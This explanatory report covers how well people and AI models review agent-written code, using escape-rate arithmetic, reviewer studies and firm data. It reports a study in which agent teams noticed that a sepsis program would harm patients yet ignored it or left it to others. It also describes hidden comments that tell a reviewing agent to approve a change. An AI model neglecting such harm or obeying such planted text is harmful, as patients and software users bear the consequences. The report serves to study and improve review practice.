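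Accepted code can also fail to do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show a reviewer that the change worked.

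## How much review catches, by people and by models

The escape rate, meaning the share of changes that are still wrong after review, follows from two other rates:

*escape rate* = *error rate* × (1 − *catch rate*)

With the earlier figures of 20% wrong and 60% caught, 8% of changes are still wrong after review. The formula assumes that authors correctly repair everything the reviewer catches, which is optimistic given how many of the operating-system fixes described earlier were wrong.

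A second reviewer who also catches 60%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, cuts the 8% to 3.2%. One who catches a quarter of what the first reviewer missed cuts it to 6%. Testing each reviewer alone can't distinguish these cases, because someone who finds 83% of the mistakes the first reviewer caught and 25% of those the first reviewer missed also catches 60% overall.

The total number of mistakes also depends on the number of changes. If a team adopts agents that make half as many mistakes per change, but the number of changes doubles, the total stays the same.

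| | Changes | Wrong before review | Catch rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60% | 8 (8%) |
| With agents, reviewers keep up | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60% | 8 (4%) |
| With agents, reviewers rush | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40% | 12 (6%) |

If reviewers maintain their catch rate, the escape rate halves, but users receive as many mistakes as before. If the extra reading lowers the catch rate to 40%, users receive 50% more mistakes than before, even though the escape rate has fallen from 8% to 6%.

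### How many planted issues people find

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know what is wrong with the code, so they often plant the faults themselves. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs. About 30% were functional defects, such as faulty logic. The rest made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The researchers avoided very obvious bugs, such as those that crash the program.

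The reviewers were 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. Working without help, they found a median of 50% of the planted issues, and their years of experience made no measurable difference to how many they found. The median is close to the rates at which engineers in the PSP courses caught defects in their own code.

Reviewers did worst on the two longest programs. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated how the odds of finding an issue varied by program, after adjusting for the type of issue and the reviewer's experience. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding an issue in the maze program (75 to 164 lines, depending on the language) would have about a 20% chance of finding a similar one in the stopwatch program (258 to 528 lines) and about a 12% chance in a set of text functions (426 to 509 lines). Only the difference between the maze program and the text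 functions was statistically clear, and the programs also differed in ways other than length.

Most real changes are made to large projects that the reviewer has to understand, whereas experimenters keep the work small so that people finish it. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position in a change affects what reviewers find. It used only five files because a longer review would probably have made more participants give up. The 50% may therefore be too high for large changes, though it may also be too low for reviewers who know the project well.

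The effect of reading speed is harder to assess. The 72 reviews in the 2024 experiment took over 50 hours, or roughly 40 minutes each, but the reviewers chose their own pace. A slow reviewer may be more careful or may be struggling with harder code, so researchers would have to assign time limits to isolate the effect of speed.

### How a model's comments steer the reviewer

The same developers also reviewed programs with a model's comments in front of them. In one condition, GPT-4 wrote the comments, given only the code and a request for a detailed review. In another, the researchers wrote a review covering every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatically generated.

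| | No comments supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review, average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted issues. If a developer who finds 50% had worked independently of the model, the two together would have missed 0.50 × 0.58, or 29%, and found 71%. Developers who started from GPT-4's review found 50%, the same as with no help. They therefore added only about eight points, or roughly one in seven of the issues the model had missed. (This mixes an average with a median, so it is approximate.)

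The developers concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged. One issue GPT-4 missed was in a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16, so 255 would have become 377 instead of FF. GPT-4 also raised many minor points. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6.

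The model's comments didn't save the developers time or make them more confident. Even the complete review didn't save them time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only after the developer has submitted comments. This delay helps less as models improve. For example, a developer might find one in seven of the issues the model missed when starting from its review, but half of them when reviewing independently first. With a model that finds 42% of issues, the delay would then raise the combined total from about 50% to 71%. With a model that finds 90%, it would raise the total from about 91% to 95%.

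*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that developers looked longer at code labelled as coming from a model, although they said they applied the same standards to all code. Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean that they found more errors.

### False alarms

GPT-4's catch rate is out of date because current models are much stronger and, as agents, can run the program while they review it. But a higher catch rate isn't enough if the reviewer also flags a lot of correct code.

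The developers dropped about a fifth of GPT-4's comments. This is only a rough estimate of its false alarm rate, because they may have kept some wrong comments and dropped some valid ones. More recently, Aggarwal and Hu tested models on a related task, checking for overly strict tests. Two models caught 89% of the faulty cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

Suppose a code reviewer had the same rates. If 100 of 1,000 changes are wrong, the reviewer flags 89 of them and 36 correct changes, so 71% of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags about nine of them and 40 correct changes, so only 18% of its flags are right. Its error rates haven't changed, but a developer who checks its flags will now mostly find nothing wrong. As the code improves, a model reviewer needs a lower false-alarm rate to remain useful.

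### When agents review other agents of the same model

Agents can also check one another, often with the same model in every role. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The experiment used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

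One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases.

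Single agents generally gave more weight to catching sepsis than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 points with Opus 4.1, and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, and Mythos Preview had the smallest, 3 points, on another job, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation.

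Srinivasan and colleagues required an agent to approve each module before it counted as finished. They tried using dedicated reviewing agents, the other coders or the manager as reviewers, but none of these reliably closed the gap. Asking reviewers to test the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

A model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. When agents in teams did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present.

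The table shows how many more sepsis cases the other arrangements caught than the basic team, in percentage points across all five models. The last column gives the difference after adjusting for whether the agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
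| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Most of its benefit disappears after adjustment, which suggests that it helped by getting someone to test the whole program and fix it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own modules. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable approach on both jobs. The group chat's gain may have been due to chance.

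These results concern a choice between conflicting goals, such as treating more patients and keeping costs down, so they don't give a catch rate for ordinary defects. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements. On the recommender, the same three behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. But the experiment shows that adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee that anybody checks the whole system.

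In Epoch AI's test, models also preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer without this preference can still repeat the author's mistake, as the correlated errors between models showed. A model from another company may help, but the team has to check whether it finds what the first one missed.

### What happened to review at firms that adopted agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events, including code changes, tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't yet. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends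 without the tools.

Chen and Stratton found that after adopting coding agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tasks and projects rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden an increase in finished work, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take from its description. They found no sign that tasks had become larger.

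They attribute the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and more changes needed revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, review time rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The size of pull requests didn't change significantly.

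More requests for changes could mean that the code got worse, that reviewers found more of its mistakes, or that they became stricter about code that worked. The error and catch rates in this table are invented, but each row matches the rise from 13% to 25%.

| Explanation | Wrong per 100 changes | Catch rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code got worse | 21.7 → 41.7 | 60% → 60% | 8.7 → 16.7 |
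| Reviewers found more of the mistakes | 32.5 → 32.5 | 40% → 77% | 19.5 → 7.5 |
| Reviewers became stricter about working code | 21.7 → 21.7 | 60% → 60% | 8.7 → 8.7 |

If the code got worse and reviewers caught the same share of mistakes, many more would reach users, especially with 23% more pull requests. Catching a larger share would reduce that number. There is some evidence that review has become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company now required a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code, after such code had caused outages.

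*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a November update with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, and approval took 56% longer. Completed tasks rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline, so the earlier finding of no measurable rise may not hold for newer agents. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which makes a large increase in escaped mistakes less likely. But a bug report may arrive long after the mistake, and the data don't include outages.

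Woodruff had expected reviewers to start approving code without reading it properly, but says the study changed that view. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43% more labour into reviewing and 23% less into coding. People already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews, so a firm can't easily add review capacity by hiring newcomers. Woodruff points out that firms paying for this kind of tracking are probably more disciplined than most.

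*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews by 669 developers in 103 code repositories became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause. Reviewers in some places may be reading less carefully for reasons that have little to do with AI. Developers who worked with agents also tested somewhat more and wrote pull-request descriptions that were 77% longer.

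### What developers say about their reviews

A LeadDev survey asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe how they review AI-generated code. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45% of them, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer and so had an interest in results that present review as overloaded.

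In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Some of this manual review probably catches only a small share of errors.

Two-thirds of survey respondents said pull requests had grown, but the August version of Chen and Stratton's study, which used firms' records, found no significant change in size. Respondents may be remembering the largest pull requests, or their firms may differ from Jellyfish's customers. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers experience than of how much code they receive.

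Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said their organisations track no review measures. Most of these organisations therefore can't calculate an escape rate or tell whether a faster review process has made their software worse.

### The argument for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. The paper, published in June, presents no new data. Its argument has three parts:

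- Agents can do everything that reviewers do, at lower cost. They can find defects, enforce style, explain changes to colleagues and keep a team informed.
- Having agents write code and people review it doesn't work. People can't see subtle mistakes by reading hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve them, and they can't keep up with the volume.
- The benefit of human review no longer covers its cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and changes wait a day or more for an answer.

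Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

Some of the evidence supports this. Unaided developers missed half of the planted issues in small programs, and reviewing has slowed at firms that use agents. The reverse-engineering test showed that current models read code well. A reviewing agent can also run the tests and try its own inputs, which a person who only reads the change doesn't do.

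The paper's own evidence is weaker. Its main benchmark, SWE-bench, measures whether agents can write fixes, and an agent that writes good fixes may still miss mistakes in someone else's. The benchmark also contains many faulty tasks. For reviewing, Monperrus relies mainly on papers from 2022 and 2023 about systems that current agents surpassed long ago. One of these papers compares the quality of models' comments with that of people's, which doesn't show how many defects each finds. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, but an agent can give different answers when run twice on the same task.

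The claim that human review becomes a formality fits the survey better than it fits the firms' records. People at the firms spent longer reviewing and asked for more changes, which doesn't look like automatic approval, although the records don't show how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

A more serious problem is that reviewers can miss the same mistakes. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and proposes requiring approval from several independent agents. Suppose 20% of changes are wrong and each agent catches 60% of the mistakes. If three agents were fully independent, only 1.3% of all changes would be wrong and still pass review. But if 30% of the mistakes are ones that no model can detect, that figure will be at least 6%, however many agents take part. This concern is realistic, because programs by different agents failed on the same inputs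 in the launch experiment, which Monperrus co-authored.

Requiring every agent to approve also adds false alarms. If three agents each wrongly block 10% of correct changes, independently of one another, together they block about 27%.

Knowing which changes need a person is also hard. Monperrus would keep people for changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. But agents often fail to notice that a requirement is missing, and a change can look harmless when it isn't, like the typo fix that could have replaced a load balancer. People have the same problem. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

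Finally, an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code, telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists. This alone is a strong reason to have a person review code from unknown contributors.

The argument against requiring human review is strongest for small, reversible changes with good tests. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes already go out without human review. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the option to skip it until their record improves. CodeRabbit sells an alternative to human review, and one company's practice doesn't show how many mistakes get through.

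### Dividing the work among tests, models and people

An extra review is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the review. In the example at the start, 8% of changes were still wrong after one review. A second reviewer who catches a quarter of those prevents a mistake in 2% of changes. If that review costs $50, it is worthwhile when the average missed mistake costs more than $2,500. A second reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's prevents a mistake in 4.8% of changes, which lowers that threshold to about $1,040.

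Tests and model reviewers can check code against a written requirement. More reviews of the same kind won't reveal an unstated assumption, such as one about two-digit years, but a person who knows what the users need can spot it.

| | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse | Mistakes are expensive or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements are clear** | Tests, a static analyser and a model reviewer; people check a random sample | The same checks, plus an oracle where one exists, a reviewer from another model family and a person who knows that part of the code |
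| **Requirements are unclear** | The author asks, or lists the assumptions for the user to confirm; then the same checks as for clear requirements | A person settles the requirements before anyone writes the code, then reviews the finished change against them |

In the invoicing program, a new button colour needs little more than automatic checks. A change to how the program rounds tax follows a clear rule but can cause expensive mistakes, so it is worth comparing the results with a trusted calculation in thousands of cases and having somebody who understands tax review the change. A request to "clean up old customer records" is unclear, and deletions are hard to reverse, so a person should decide which records count as old before an agent deletes any. The changes that Gill lists as needing an engineer responsible for the area include those to payments, access rights, database structures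 and interfaces that other programs depend on.

When a person and a model both review a change, the person should write comments before seeing the model's. When several agents build something together, one of them or a person needs to be responsible for the finished system and have the authority to change any part of it. Somebody also has to be accountable for the result. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said that if an agent writes the code, another agent reviews it and an automated system merges it, the person who requested the change is accountable, while 14% named the person who approved it.

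A team can estimate how often mistakes escape its automatic checks by reviewing a random sample of the changes that passed. Suppose a developer carefully reviews 100 of these changes and finds mistakes in five. The escape rate appears to be 5%, with a range of about 2% to 11% from sampling error alone. If the developer catches only half of the mistakes, as in the experiment with planted issues, the true rate is nearer 10%.
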